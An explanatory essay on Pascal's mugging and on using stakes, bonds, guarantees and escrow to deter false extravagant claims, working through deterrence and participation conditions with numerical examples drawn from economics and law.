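# Demanding stakes from those who make extravagant, unverifiable offers

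## What an extravagant offer is and why words cannot support it

An extravagant offer is a promise so large that even a tiny chance of its being kept seems to justify accepting it. The claimant, who makes the offer, promises to deliver something enormous later in return for something small now. The acceptor, who receives the offer, has to decide before anyone can check the claim. Philosophers have mostly studied such offers as a puzzle about rational choice. Economists have studied a more ordinary underlying problem, how anyone comes to believe a stranger who profits from being believed. One practical defence is to demand a stake, something of value that the claimant puts up and loses if the claim proves false.

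The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the standard example as a short dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger stops the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley but has forgotten to bring a weapon, so he offers a deal instead. If Pascal hands over his wallet now, the mugger will come to his house tomorrow with double its contents. Pascal refuses, even when the mugger offers ten times the contents. The mugger then asks Pascal how likely he thinks it is that the promise will be kept. Pascal says "1 in a 1,000", so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that his wallet holds 10 livres, and while there may be a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing 100 livres tomorrow, the chance of seeing 20,000 is much lower because he doubts the mugger has that much money.

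The mugger then stops offering ordinary money and claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with magical powers to grant any finite amount of money or happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers at one in a quadrillion (a 1 followed by 15 zeros), and the chance that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous, at one in 10 quadrillion. Because Pascal has given the same probability to every promise, the mugger only has to make a large enough one. Pascal values his 10 livres at one happy day of life, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make a fair deal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion. Pascal admits that he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the money.

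### The rule that gets Pascal into trouble

Pascal is following the respectable rule of choosing the action with the greatest expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, illustrates this with a fair coin that pays $6 on heads and costs $4 on tails. The bet is worth $1 on average (half of $6 minus half of $4), so the agent should take it. People who follow the rule avoid lotteries and casinos, and over many repetitions of a bet the average result approaches the expected value.

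Applied to an offer, the rule needs three numbers. The price, *c*, is everything the acceptor gives up by accepting. The promised value, *V*, is what the acceptor would gain if the claim were true, and the credence, *p*, is the probability the acceptor gives to its being true. The acceptor should accept when

*pV* > *c*.

In the alley, *c* is 1 happy day, *p* is 10⁻¹⁶ and *V* is 10¹⁸ happy days. So *pV* is 100, and Pascal expects to gain 99 days. A lower credence would not have saved him if it stayed fixed as the promise grew. If his credence had been a million times lower, at 10⁻²², the promise of 10¹⁸ days would have been worth only a ten-thousandth of a day to him, and he would have refused. The mugger would then have added six zeros to the promise, bringing the expected gain back to 99 days. For any fixed credence above zero, the mugger can promise more than the break-even amount, *c*/*p*.

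Some of Bostrom's assumptions about Pascal make the mugger's task easier. Pascal has no aversion to risk, doesn't discount the future, and thinks 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, with no upper limit. Many replies to the puzzle reject one of these assumptions or the step where Pascal names his probability before he has heard the promise.

Bostrom credits the name, which is older than the dialogue, to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In the post, the mugger threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless the victim hands over five dollars. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. Even with one arrow fewer, 3^^^3 is an exponent tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

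Yudkowsky chose such a strange number because a very short program can specify a very large number. The acceptor could escape the problem if *p* shrank fast enough as *V* grew, but the usual formal versions of Occam's razor don't guarantee this. They halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of computer code needed to specify it, however large the numbers in it are. Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) illustrates this with a mugger who offers to save lives. If the mugger promises to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰), the acceptor can reply that the story would take more than 332 bits to write out, which puts its probability below about 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and makes the offer worth little. If he promises a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), the same reply works only if the story takes about a googol bits to write out, and nobody can seriously claim that it does.

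By this standard Bostrom's numbers are too small, as Yudkowsky complained. He would happily put the chance that a random stranger is a "Matrix Lord" below one in 10¹⁸, and under the rule he should then keep his money. He is right about the mathematics. But Bostrom's version may be more useful to someone facing an actual offer, since it shows that numbers anyone can write down are enough once the acceptor has settled on a fixed credence.

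People tend to laugh such offers off. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that would take them seriously because it did the calculation exactly as designed. Such an agent could lose far more than five dollars. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that the mugger can repeat the offer until the agent is broke. He could also ask the agent to spread a cult or help bomb a building instead of handing over money. What the agent gives up, *c*, therefore has to include data, permissions and effort as well as cash.

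### Why the mugger's assurances tell Pascal nothing

When Pascal asks why he should believe any of this, the mugger says "Trust me!" and argues that his word must count for at least a little. Economists call this sort of assurance cheap talk. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines it as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, meaning that no outsider can confirm it.

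Cheap talk is sometimes credible. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who is applying to a firm with two jobs. One job needs high ability, and a person of low ability does the other one better. Sally knows her own ability, but the firm thinks it is equally likely to be high or low. Suppose Sally would enjoy the demanding job if her ability were high and find it miserable if it were low. Then she will tell the firm the truth, and the firm can believe her, because a lie would put her in the wrong job.

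If the demanding job pays better and the firm has trouble monitoring performance, Sally wants the job whatever her ability. She will then say "my ability is high" whether or not it is true, so the firm learns nothing from her saying it.

The mugger is in the same position as this second Sally. A fraud wants the wallet, and so does a genuine Operator of the Seventh Dimension, who explains in Bostrom's story that Pascal's currency is worth a lot there. If some phrase made Pascal more willing to pay, both of them would use it, and it would no longer help him tell them apart. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) shows more generally that when the speaker always wants the listener to accept, messages are uninformative in every equilibrium, meaning every stable pattern of behaviour in which neither side would gain by acting differently.

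Words can convey more information when the two sides want partly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin describe a version in which Sally's ability can take any value along a scale, and the more able the firm believes she is, the more it pays her and demands of her. She would like to exaggerate somewhat, but not so much that she ends up in a job she can't handle, so even vague statements about her ability can carry some information. The mugger has no such reason to hold back, because being believed does him no harm and he can promise 1,000 quadrillion days as easily as two.

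Comparisons can be credible as well. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, the buyer will take at most one, and the seller doesn't care which. The seller can then truthfully say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. So a claimant with two offers might give believable advice on which to take, but that advice doesn't help an acceptor who wants to know whether either offer is real.

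Farrell and Rabin concede that real people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, so a stranger's word may be some evidence after all, though weak. But weak evidence is enough for Pascal's mugger. Any credence *p* above zero can satisfy the rule *pV* > *c* if *V* is large enough, and the mugger chooses *V*. His claim about *V* is also cheap talk, so he can keep raising it, without giving anything up, until *pV* exceeds *c*.

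### Sincerity, ability and checkability

Pascal doubts both that the mugger has the powers he claims and that he would use them as promised, but almost all of the improbability comes from the first doubt. He puts the chance that the powers are real at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that they are real and the mugger uses them as promised at one in 10 quadrillion. So if the mugger really were an Operator, Pascal would give him a 10% chance of keeping his word, which is much more trust than he showed him over the 10 livres.

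An offer depends on both the claimant's sincerity, meaning whether it intends to do what it says, and its ability to do it. *Deception detection research*, a chapter on what philosophers can learn from studies of lying, draws the same distinction for testimony, noting that learning from another person's words depends mostly on whether the message is sincere and competent. An inventor who honestly believes in a perpetual-motion machine is sincere but unable to deliver, while a rich man who never pays his debts is able but insincere. The acceptor loses *c* to either of them, and the credence *p* combines both risks. Demanding a stake may distinguish between them, since the debtor knows he would lose the stake and the inventor expects to get it back.

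Checkability, or whether anyone can later tell if the claim was true, doesn't appear in *pV* > *c*. An acceptor can be nearly certain of a claim that nobody will ever verify, or think a claim absurd even though it would be easy to test. The economist Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), contrasts a jeweller who states the weight of a diamond with a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". Anyone with a scale can check the jeweller's claim, but the doctor's is hard to check, mainly because it isn't clear what "best" means.

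Grossman also describes a case in between. A buyer cannot easily tell how well a car is built, even after buying it, but can easily see whether it breaks down. If badly built cars break down more often, a guarantee against breakdowns can substitute for a guarantee of good construction. The acceptor may not need to check the claim itself if they can see something that depends on whether it is true.

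The mugger's offers get harder to check as they grow. Pascal would have known by the next night whether anyone had brought him 20 livres. But 1,000 quadrillion days is about 2.7 quadrillion years, and Pascal could not confirm within an ordinary lifetime that he had received them all. If he died at a normal age, the claim would be false, but he could no longer object. Yudkowsky's acceptor, who pays to save people inside somebody else's simulation, would never see any of them. An extravagant offer can be easy to check, such as a stranger's promise of a trillion dollars by Friday, but a claimant who wants to avoid being caught has good reason to prefer promises like the mugger's.

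### Putting something behind the words

The most familiar stake is the money-back guarantee. A shop says a watch keeps good time, which the customer can't check at the counter, and agrees to refund the price if the customer is unhappy with it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's *Disclosures in warranty or guarantee advertising* (2005) says sellers should advertise a "Money Back Guarantee" only if they refund the full purchase price at the purchaser's request. A promise on those terms is not cheap talk, because the seller is more likely to owe a refund if the watch is bad. With a conditional stake like this, the claimant loses little if the claim is true and a good deal more if it is false.

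*Signaling Quality with a Money-Back Guarantee* (Moorthy and Srinivasan, 1995) models guarantees on goods that people buy from home. In the model, a guarantee signals quality because buyers return worse products more often, and each return brings transaction costs as well as the refund. The same promise therefore costs a bad seller more than it costs a good one. But if returns are very costly for the seller to handle, a good seller does better to signal quality by charging a high price. Advertising that contains no information doesn't work as a signal in the model.

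Grossman argues that where checking afterwards costs nothing, buyers will assume that a seller who won't guarantee a statement is lying, and will treat the statement as if the seller had said nothing.

All of this depends on the customer being able to collect. If the mugger offered Pascal his money back, Pascal would only have a second promise from the same stranger. A shop has premises and a reputation to protect, and a regulator may look into its advertisements. When the claimant is a stranger, the stake has to be held where the claimant can't take it back, or someone the acceptor can find has to be responsible for paying it. Most arrangements also need an arbiter to decide whether the claim was false, which may be a person, a court, a program or a vote.

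Mechanisms that do this fall into five families. With a bond, the claimant posts the stake in advance and forfeits it if the arbiter finds against the claim. With escrow, a third party or a program holds funds and releases them only on stated conditions. With insurance or a surety, a third party promises to pay if things go wrong, which for a surety means the claimant failing to perform. In a bet, the claimant and a doubter put money on opposite sides of the claim, at odds that give some indication of how confident each is. A costly signal is an act that is easier or more worthwhile for those whose claim is true, so the acceptor can learn something from the act itself without an arbiter.

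A stake can also burden an honest claimant. Arbiters make mistakes, a claimant can't use money locked up in a bond, and keeping a promise usually costs something in itself. Any calculation of how much to demand has to allow for these costs, so the table below, which uses the watch as its example, gives them their own symbols.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | For a watch with a money-back guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
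| *c* | price | everything the acceptor gives up by accepting | what the customer pays |
| *V* | promised value | what the acceptor would gain if the claim were true | the worth of a watch that keeps good time |
| *p* | credence | the probability the acceptor gives to the claim's being true | how likely the customer thinks it that the watch is good |
| *S* | stake | what the claimant loses if the arbiter judges the claim false | the refund, plus the cost of handling the return |
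| *q* | detection probability | the chance that the arbiter judges a false claim false and someone actually collects the stake | the chance that a customer with a bad watch gets the money back |
| *e* | wrongful forfeiture rate | the chance that the arbiter judges a true claim false and the claimant loses the stake | the chance that a customer returns a good watch |
| *h* | holding cost | the cost of tying up one unit of stake until the matter is settled | what the shop forgoes on each dollar it sets aside for refunds |
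| *k* | delivery cost | what it costs an honest claimant to do what it promised | the cost of supplying a good watch |

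## How large a stake has to be

A stake has to be large enough to make a false claim unprofitable and small enough that an honest claimant will still post it. The acceptor can find these limits by working out what each kind of claimant expects to earn.

### The conditions

A fraud collects the price *c* and delivers nothing. Tying up the stake *S* costs the fraud *hS*. With probability *q* the arbiter finds the claim false and someone collects the stake, so the fraud also loses *qS* on average. That leaves an expected profit of *c* − *qS* − *hS*. The stake deters the fraud when this is negative, which gives the deterrence condition:

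(*q* + *h*)*S* > *c*.

An honest claimant also collects *c* and pays *hS*, but spends *k* on keeping the promise. The arbiter wrongly finds against an honest claimant with probability *e*, which costs *eS* on average. Expected profit is *c* − *k* − *eS* − *hS*, so taking part makes sense under the participation condition:

(*e* + *h*)*S* ≤ *c* − *k*.

A workable stake must therefore be more than *c*/(*q* + *h*) and at most (*c* − *k*)/(*e* + *h*). Such a number exists only if

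(*e* + *h*)/(*q* + *h*) < (*c* − *k*)/*c*.

For every dollar the stake costs a fraud, it has to cost an honest claimant less than what the claimant keeps from each dollar of the price after paying for delivery. If honest claimants keep 60 cents of each dollar, the stake has to cost them less than 60 cents for every dollar it costs a fraud.

The acceptor may also want to break even on false claims. If the forfeited stake goes to the acceptor, a false claim costs them *c* and brings in *qS* on average. It costs them nothing on average under the indemnity condition:

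*qS* ≥ *c*.

This is slightly harder to meet than the deterrence condition, because the fraud bears the holding cost but the acceptor doesn't receive it.

All of this assumes that the fraudster keeps the payment even after losing the stake. Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a proposal for penalising contradictory records in supply chains, calculates the stake both with and without that assumption. If a liar keeps the gain, the stake has to exceed the gain divided by *q*. If detection also reverses the gain, the stake only has to exceed (1 − *q*)/*q* times the gain. At *q* = 0.5, the stake must exceed twice the gain in the first case and the gain itself in the second. Cochinescu recommends planning for the larger figure, since the customer may have installed the counterfeit part and the payment may have cleared before anyone proves the fraud.

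A refund on its own is a weak stake. A shop that sells bad watches for $100 and refunds 80% of its customers still keeps an average of $20 per watch, minus the cost of handling returns.

If the acceptor gives up data or permissions instead of money, these may be worth much more or much less to the claimant than to the acceptor. The deterrence condition then needs the claimant's gain in place of *c*, while the indemnity condition still needs the acceptor's loss. Law enforcement involves a similar choice. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) recommends a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, if that probability is fixed and offenders care only about average outcomes. The fine is based on harm in order to permit acts that benefit the offender more than they hurt others. An acceptor who wants to deter all false claims should use the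 claimant's gain instead.

### Why the promised value drops out

None of these conditions contains *V*, the promised value, because a fraud never intends to supply it and so earns the same whatever its size. Suppose a stranger asks for $5, as Yudkowsky's mugger did, and ignore holding costs for now.

| Detection probability *q* | Stake needed to cancel a $5 gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10 |
| 0.01 | $500 |
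| one in a million | $5 million |
| 0 | no stake is enough |

A fraud breaks even at exactly these amounts, so the stake must be slightly larger to deter one. The figures are the same whether the stranger promises $50 or 1,000 quadrillion happy days. But a bigger promise can affect them indirectly. It may persuade the acceptor to hand over more, which raises *c*, and it may be harder to check, which lowers *q*, sometimes almost to zero.

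The cost of tying up a stake doesn't solve the problem in the last row. In principle, an acceptor could demand a stake large enough for this holding cost alone to deter every fraud, even with no chance of detection. But honest claimants would leave first, because they would pay the same holding cost and also have to pay for delivery.

The acceptor also needs the right *q*. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous AI agents, uses a deterrence condition to set a minimum stake. It estimates the chance of detection separately for different kinds of verification and attack. For an agent that substitutes a completely different output, the estimate is close to 1. Within each kind of verification, it then averages over the attacks that agents encounter.

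That average could be dangerous if attackers can choose their method. If there were two equally common ways to steal $5, one that the arbiter always catches and one that it catches 1% of the time, the average *q* would be 0.505 and a $10 stake would look sufficient. But an attacker who always used the second method would lose only 10 cents of the stake on average. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) avoids this problem by calculating a separate ratio for each form of cheating and using the largest. Each ratio is the temptation to cheat divided by how much cheating raises the chance of detection.

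The same ratio applies to a claimant who could deliver but would rather not. Cheating saves this claimant *k* and raises the chance of losing the stake from *e* to *q*, so the stake has to be at least *k*/(*q* − *e*). The holding cost doesn't affect this minimum because the claimant pays it either way. If the arbiter is as likely to rule against a true claim as a false one, no stake gives the claimant a reason to deliver.

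### A worked example

Suppose the price (*c*) is $100 and honest delivery costs $40 (*k*). The arbiter wrongly condemns 2% of true claims (*e*), and tying up each dollar of stake costs $0.03 (*h*). An honest claimant can then afford a stake of up to ($100 − $40)/(0.02 + 0.03), or $1,200.

If the arbiter catches 80% of false claims, deterrence takes a stake of more than $100/0.83, or about $120.48. The indemnity condition raises the minimum to $100/0.8, or $125. Stakes from $125 to $1,200 therefore satisfy all three conditions, which gives the acceptor plenty of room for error. (A stake of only $52 would be enough to make an able claimant deliver, but a fraud with nothing to deliver would still expect to make about $57.)

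If the arbiter catches only 8% of false claims, a stake must exceed $100/0.08, or $1,250, to deter them. Honest claimants won't stake more than $1,200, so no stake can deter false claims without also driving honest claimants away.

| Detection probability *q* | Stake *S* | Honest claimant's expected profit | Fraud's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $125 | $53.75 | −$3.75 |
| 0.8 | $1,200 | $0 | −$896 |
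| 0.05 | $1,200 | $0 | $4 |
| 0.05 | $1,250 | −$2.50 | $0 |

The third row is worrying because fraud is more profitable than honesty, even though a $1,200 bond on a $100 deal looks like impressive evidence of good faith.

The acceptor could raise *q* above about 5.3%, which would create a narrow range of stakes that deter frauds and keep honest claimants, but *q* would have to reach 8.3% to indemnify the acceptor as well. If the stake were kept in an account that paid enough interest to cancel the holding cost, stakes between $2,000 and $3,000 would work even at *q* = 0.05. Paying more can also help. At a price of $110, honest claimants can afford stakes up to $1,400 and frauds drop out above $1,375, but the acceptor would lose about $40 on average to any fraud who applied anyway.

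Javarone, Leonardos and Ventre (2026), in *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms*, find similar competing constraints in programmes that reward people with unique digital tokens. One person can file false claims under many identities, so the issuer delays everyone's payment and audits claims at random in the meantime. The delay has to be long enough to make false claims unprofitable and short enough that genuine participants still take part. When detection is poor and rewards are large, there may be no delay that does both. The issuer then has to cut the reward, make identities more expensive or get better at detecting fraud.

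A larger penalty can replace some of the waiting. In the paper's numerical example, the reward is worth 100, and raising the penalty from 10 to 200 cuts the best delay from 10.2 periods to 1.05. But if audits sometimes reject genuine claims, auditing also drives away honest participants, as *e* does here.

### Claimants who can't pay

A penalty works only if the claimant has something to lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) studies people who might cause accidents and couldn't pay for all the damage. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they own. In Shavell's model, such people engage in risky activities too often and may take too little care. If their assets are low enough and they are liable for any accident they cause, they take no care.

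For a claimant who only promises to pay a penalty later, *S* is effectively the smaller of the penalty and the claimant's wealth. Suppose a fraudster with $300 stands to gain $50 and faces a $1,000 penalty with a 10% chance of detection. The expected penalty would be $100 if the fraudster could pay in full, but with only $300 to lose it is $30, which leaves an expected profit of $20.

Making claimants post the money in advance solves the collection problem by excluding anyone who doesn't have it, including honest people. Shavell discusses a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only about $100,000, because accidents are rare. Requiring operators to have $2 million would exclude some who could easily cover the expected losses. Similarly, a $500 stake on a $5 offer would exclude an honest claimant with $200, however unlikely they were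 to lose the stake wrongly.

Shavell considers compulsory insurance as one remedy. People with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover against a $100,000 loss, 70% of the premium would pay for damage they would never have had to pay for. Requiring full cover leads to the right level of care if the insurer can observe how careful its customers are and price accordingly. If it can't, customers have no financial reason to take care. Lawmakers can also extend liability to someone with more money, such as an employer or a parent company. Pommey (2026) shows that when agents can't pay their penalties, it matters how a regulator divides the penalties between an agent and the principal who hired them, although the standard theory treats this division as irrelevant.

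The judgment-proof problem limits a famous argument for rare but very large penalties. In *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974, first published 1968) points out that catching offenders takes police, judges and juries, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. If offenders care only about the average penalty, the state can save money by catching fewer of them and fining those it catches more. By this reasoning, a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million deters as well as a 50% chance of losing $10, and is much cheaper to enforce. But Polinsky and Shavell note that a fine can't exceed the offender's wealth, and few people who try to cheat strangers out of $5 have $5 million.

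Becker's argument also fits bonds less well than fines. The state collects a fine only from people it convicts, while a bond ties up every claimant's money. At three cents on the dollar, holding a $5 million bond for a $5 deal would cost $150,000.

The cost of holding a stake limits how rare random checks can be. In the $100 example, suppose the arbiter examines only some of the claims, catches 80% of the false ones it examines and wrongly condemns 2% of the true ones. With no holding cost, the acceptor could make checks as rare as they liked, provided claimants could afford the stakes. With a holding cost of three cents on the dollar, the arbiter has to examine at least one claim in 38. If it examines fewer, no stake works because tying up the money costs honest claimants too much.

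Very large penalties may also change *q*. Polinsky and Shavell cite work suggesting that high penalties can make juries less willing to convict and make offenders try harder to avoid detection. Similarly, an arbiter might well hesitate to take $5 million from someone over $5.

### Why large stakes are hard on honest claimants

The participation condition assumes that claimants care only about averages. At the $1,200 limit, an honest claimant spends $36 on holding costs and loses an average of $24 to wrongful forfeiture, which together use up the $60 profit. But that claimant actually has a 98% chance of keeping the stake and a 2% chance of losing all $1,200 after doing everything they promised.

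Most people would want to be paid for taking that risk. An honest claimant with $1,300 in savings who is risk-averse in a standard way, treating every halving of their wealth as equally bad, would stake at most about $935. Someone with less money would have a lower limit.

Risk-averse frauds are also easier to deter, so a smaller stake is often enough. Polinsky and Shavell give both reasons for lowering fines when people are risk-averse. In the example with *q* = 0.8, an acceptor would do better to ask for a little more than $125 than for the full $1,200.

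Frauds may be less cautious than honest claimants. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in which the number of offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his model, that means offenders like risk. If people who make false claims resemble them, a small chance of a huge loss will put off honest claimants more than frauds, and spending money on better detection will do more good than raising the stake.

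### Who should get the forfeited stake

A forfeited stake would naturally go to the acceptor, who has lost *c*, but this gives the acceptor a reason to say that a true claim was false. With a $1,200 stake on a $100 deal, a successful false accusation may be worth more to the acceptor than what the claimant delivered. If the arbiter relies on the acceptor's evidence, *e* will rise.

*Blunt Honesty, Incentives, and Knowledge Exchange* (Knuteson, 2016) gets around this by sending forfeited money to a charity. A buyer who wants the answer to a question gives a broker $100 plus a $100 deposit. The seller hands over the answer and $50. The broker keeps $50 whatever happens. If the buyer proves by an agreed date that the answer was right, the buyer gets the deposit back and the seller receives $100, a $50 profit. If the buyer proves it was wrong, the buyer still gets only the deposit back, the seller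 loses the $50, and the charity receives $100. If the buyer proves neither, the seller gets the $50 back and the charity receives $150.

The buyer therefore pays the same $100 whether the answer is right or wrong, and has no financial reason within the scheme to lie about it. The deposit gives the buyer a reason to report back. Knuteson allows a full refund for a wrong answer only if everyone agrees in advance on a test that the broker can carry out alone, because the buyer then can't influence the result.

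The charity has to be independent of everyone involved, including the broker. Destroying the stake avoids any doubt about the charity's independence, but it is wasteful. Becker treats the social cost of a fine as about zero, because somebody else receives what the offender pays. If the arbiter destroys a stake that is a useful asset, the claimant loses it and nobody else receives it.

Both arrangements also remove a possible reward for catching frauds. Cochinescu would use part of the stake to pay whoever proves that a record is false. Monitoring is expensive and only the first person to report a contradiction gets paid, so people may monitor too little even with a reward. A larger reward could raise *q*, but it could also let a fraud recover part of the stake by having a friend make the report, which would lower the effective stake much as bribing the arbiter would. Cochinescu lets the exact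 split vary by system.

### What honest claimants pay for deterrence

Even when nobody lies, claimants pay for the arrangements that discourage lying. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, November 2026) measures this cost when several people have claims on an estate too small to pay them all. The usual division rules never give a claimant less for claiming more, so people have a reason to exaggerate. Courts respond by demanding evidence and punishing false claims, so even honest claimants have to gather evidence and hire lawyers.

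In the model, each claimant can ask for any amount up to the whole estate. Supporting the true part of a claim costs a certain amount per dollar, and supporting any false part costs at least as much. To keep claimants from asking for less than the estate owes them, the cost of supporting a true dollar must be no more than the smallest amount that claiming an extra dollar could add to their award. To keep them from asking for more than they are owed, the cost of supporting a false dollar must be at least the largest amount that claiming an extra dollar could add.

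The most common rule, which divides the estate in proportion to the claims, guarantees honesty only if true claims cost nothing to prove and each dollar falsely claimed costs the claimant at least a dollar. Someone who claims nearly the whole estate against one tiny rival already receives almost all of it, so another dollar of claim would add almost nothing to the award and wouldn't be worth even a small cost to prove.

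Zumer and colleagues show that another rule, TAL-1/*N*, works across the widest range of costs. With *N* claimants, it guarantees honesty when a true dollar costs at most 1/*N* to support and a false dollar costs at least 1 − 1/*N*. With ten claimants, those limits are 10 cents and 90 cents. With two, the rule matches the Talmud's Contested Garment rule, under which each extra dollar claimed adds 50 cents to the award.

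Suppose an estate of $100 has two claimants, one entitled to $100 and the other to $50, and each dollar claimed costs 20 cents to prove if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. The Contested Garment rule awards them $75 and $25. Neither can gain by lying, but they spend $20 and $10 on proof, which uses up $30 of the $100. The court can't necessarily make true claims cheaper to prove, because the evidence rules and investigations that raise the cost of lying can also raise the cost of honest proof. In the model's worst case, each of *N* claimants is entitled to the whole estate, each dollar of a true claim costs 1/*N* dollars to prove, and the total cost of proof equals the value of the estate.

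Raising *S* likewise raises what both honest claimants and frauds expect to pay. In the $100 example, a stake just large enough to cancel a fraud's profit costs an honest claimant about $6 when *q* is 0.8, about $38 when *q* is 0.1, and $62.50 when *q* is 0.05. The last figure is more than the $60 the claimant would have made from the deal.

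## Whether demanding a stake answers Pascal's mugger

The stake needed to deter a fraud doesn't grow with the size of the promise, which suggests a way out for Pascal. He could stop arguing about probabilities and ask the mugger to leave something valuable with an innkeeper they both trust, who would give it to Pascal if the magic doesn't happen.

The argument for demanding a stake is that anyone able to deliver an enormous *V* could easily post a small stake. If the stake fully covers what the acceptor might lose, accepting can't leave them worse off, so they don't need to estimate *p* or *V*. They should therefore deal only with claimants who post such a stake.

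### Whether the mugger could afford a stake

Bostrom's mugger should easily be able to leave 10 livres at an inn as a stake. He says the Seventh Dimension needs hard currency, partly for its orphans, but someone who can produce any number of livres doesn't need Pascal's 10.

The premise works best against claimants who say they can do anything. Others have better excuses for not leaving a stake. An inventor with a real cure may have no money, and someone whose powers begin tomorrow may have nothing to leave today.

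*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023), published in the journal *Dialogue*, continues Bostrom's dialogue. Pascal has just come back from St. Petersburg, where he played a coin-flipping game whose prize doubles with every head. He paid a million rubles to play because the expected winnings are unlimited, and he won only four. But he had at least checked that the house had money, and it had shown him stacks of cash. The mugger shows him nothing and even presents this as an advantage of his offer, saying that the only risk is that he won't keep his promise.

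### What full cover settles

Suppose a forfeited stake goes to the acceptor. Leaving aside wrongful forfeiture, accepting is worth on average

*pV* + (1 − *p*)*qS* − *c*.

If *qS* is at least *c* (the indemnity condition), this comes to at least *p*(*V* − *c*), which can't be negative as long as the promise is worth more than the price. So Pascal can accept without estimating *p*, and all he needs to know about *V* is that it exceeds *c*.

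He has to estimate *q* instead, which is usually easier because it depends on the innkeeper and the terms of the deal. But if nobody could ever tell whether the mugger had kept his promise, *q* would be zero and the stake would cover nothing. Money also can't make up for every kind of loss, such as a leak of secret data.

Even if both premises hold, they show only that Pascal can safely accept a fully covered offer, not that he should refuse an uncovered one. People often take uncovered gambles, and doing so is sensible when the odds are good enough. To justify refusing, Pascal needs some reason to think that a mugger who won't post a stake is a bad bet.

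### What Pascal learns when the mugger refuses

Refusing to post a stake is evidence against the claim. Suppose 90% of truthful claimants would post the stake and only 1% of frauds would. Then 10% of truthful claimants refuse and 99% of frauds do, so a fraud is 9.9 times as likely to refuse as a truthful claimant. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, a refusal divides the odds that the claim is true by 9.9.

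Early in the conversation, Pascal put the chance that the mugger would keep an ordinary promise about money at one in 1,000. That chance would fall to about one in 9,900 if the mugger refused to post a stake, and rise to about one in 12 if he posted one.

These figures hold only if posting a stake is a bad deal for nearly every fraud. If frauds expected never to lose the stake, perhaps 90% of them would post it too, and Pascal would learn nothing from whether the mugger posted it.

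Hiller and Hasan also treat the request for the wallet as evidence. A being with vast powers seems much less likely than an ordinary crook to bother with 10 livres, so asking for them makes it less likely that the mugger has such powers. Bostrom's mugger argues that his word must count at least a little in his favour, but if Hiller and Hasan are right, a claim of unlimited power can count against him when he also asks for a small sum.

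### Why the mugger can still raise his offer

A tenfold drop in probability isn't enough to justify Pascal in keeping his wallet. His credence in the magical promise was 10⁻¹⁶, and the mugger's refusal to put up a stake lowers it to about 10⁻¹⁷. A promise of 10¹⁸ happy days is then still worth about 10 days to him, and his wallet is worth one, so by his own rule he should hand it over.

Let *u* be the chance that a truthful claimant cannot or will not post a stake (10% in the example). If nearly all frauds refuse, a refusal lowers Pascal's credence from *p* to about *pu*, which leaves the offer worth *pVu*. A lower *u*, like a lower *p*, would help Pascal only until the mugger raised *V* to compensate.

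Pascal can't set *u* to zero unless he is certain that no truthful claimant could have a reason to refuse, and the mugger can always invent one, such as an oath Operators swear against gambling. More powerful claimants may have fewer reasons to refuse, so *u* could shrink as the promise grows, but an oath would bind a being who can grant 10³⁰ days as firmly as one who can grant 10¹⁸.

So an agent that maximises expected value, and puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be, can't justify "no stake, no deal" by pointing to the refusal alone. Something else has to stop *pVu* from growing. Philosophers have proposed several ways to do this, all with drawbacks.

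### Limiting what a promise can be worth

One option is to cap utility, the measure of how good an outcome is for the agent. Suppose nothing could be worth more to Pascal than 5 × 10¹⁶ happy days. Before Pascal asks for a stake, the mugger's best possible promise is worth 5 days in expectation, and Pascal should pay. If the mugger refuses to put up a stake, the promise is worth about half a day, and Pascal should keep his wallet. Asking for a stake changes what Pascal should do here because the mugger cannot make up for his refusal by promising something worth more.

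But it is hard to say where to set the bound. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that a high bound leaves the agent open to muggings, while an immortal agent with a low bound might eventually reach it and have no reason to do anything more.

A more general difficulty is that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features, as Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. It may be reckless, giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of something sufficiently enormous. It may be timid, sometimes passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may deny transitivity, which says that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C.

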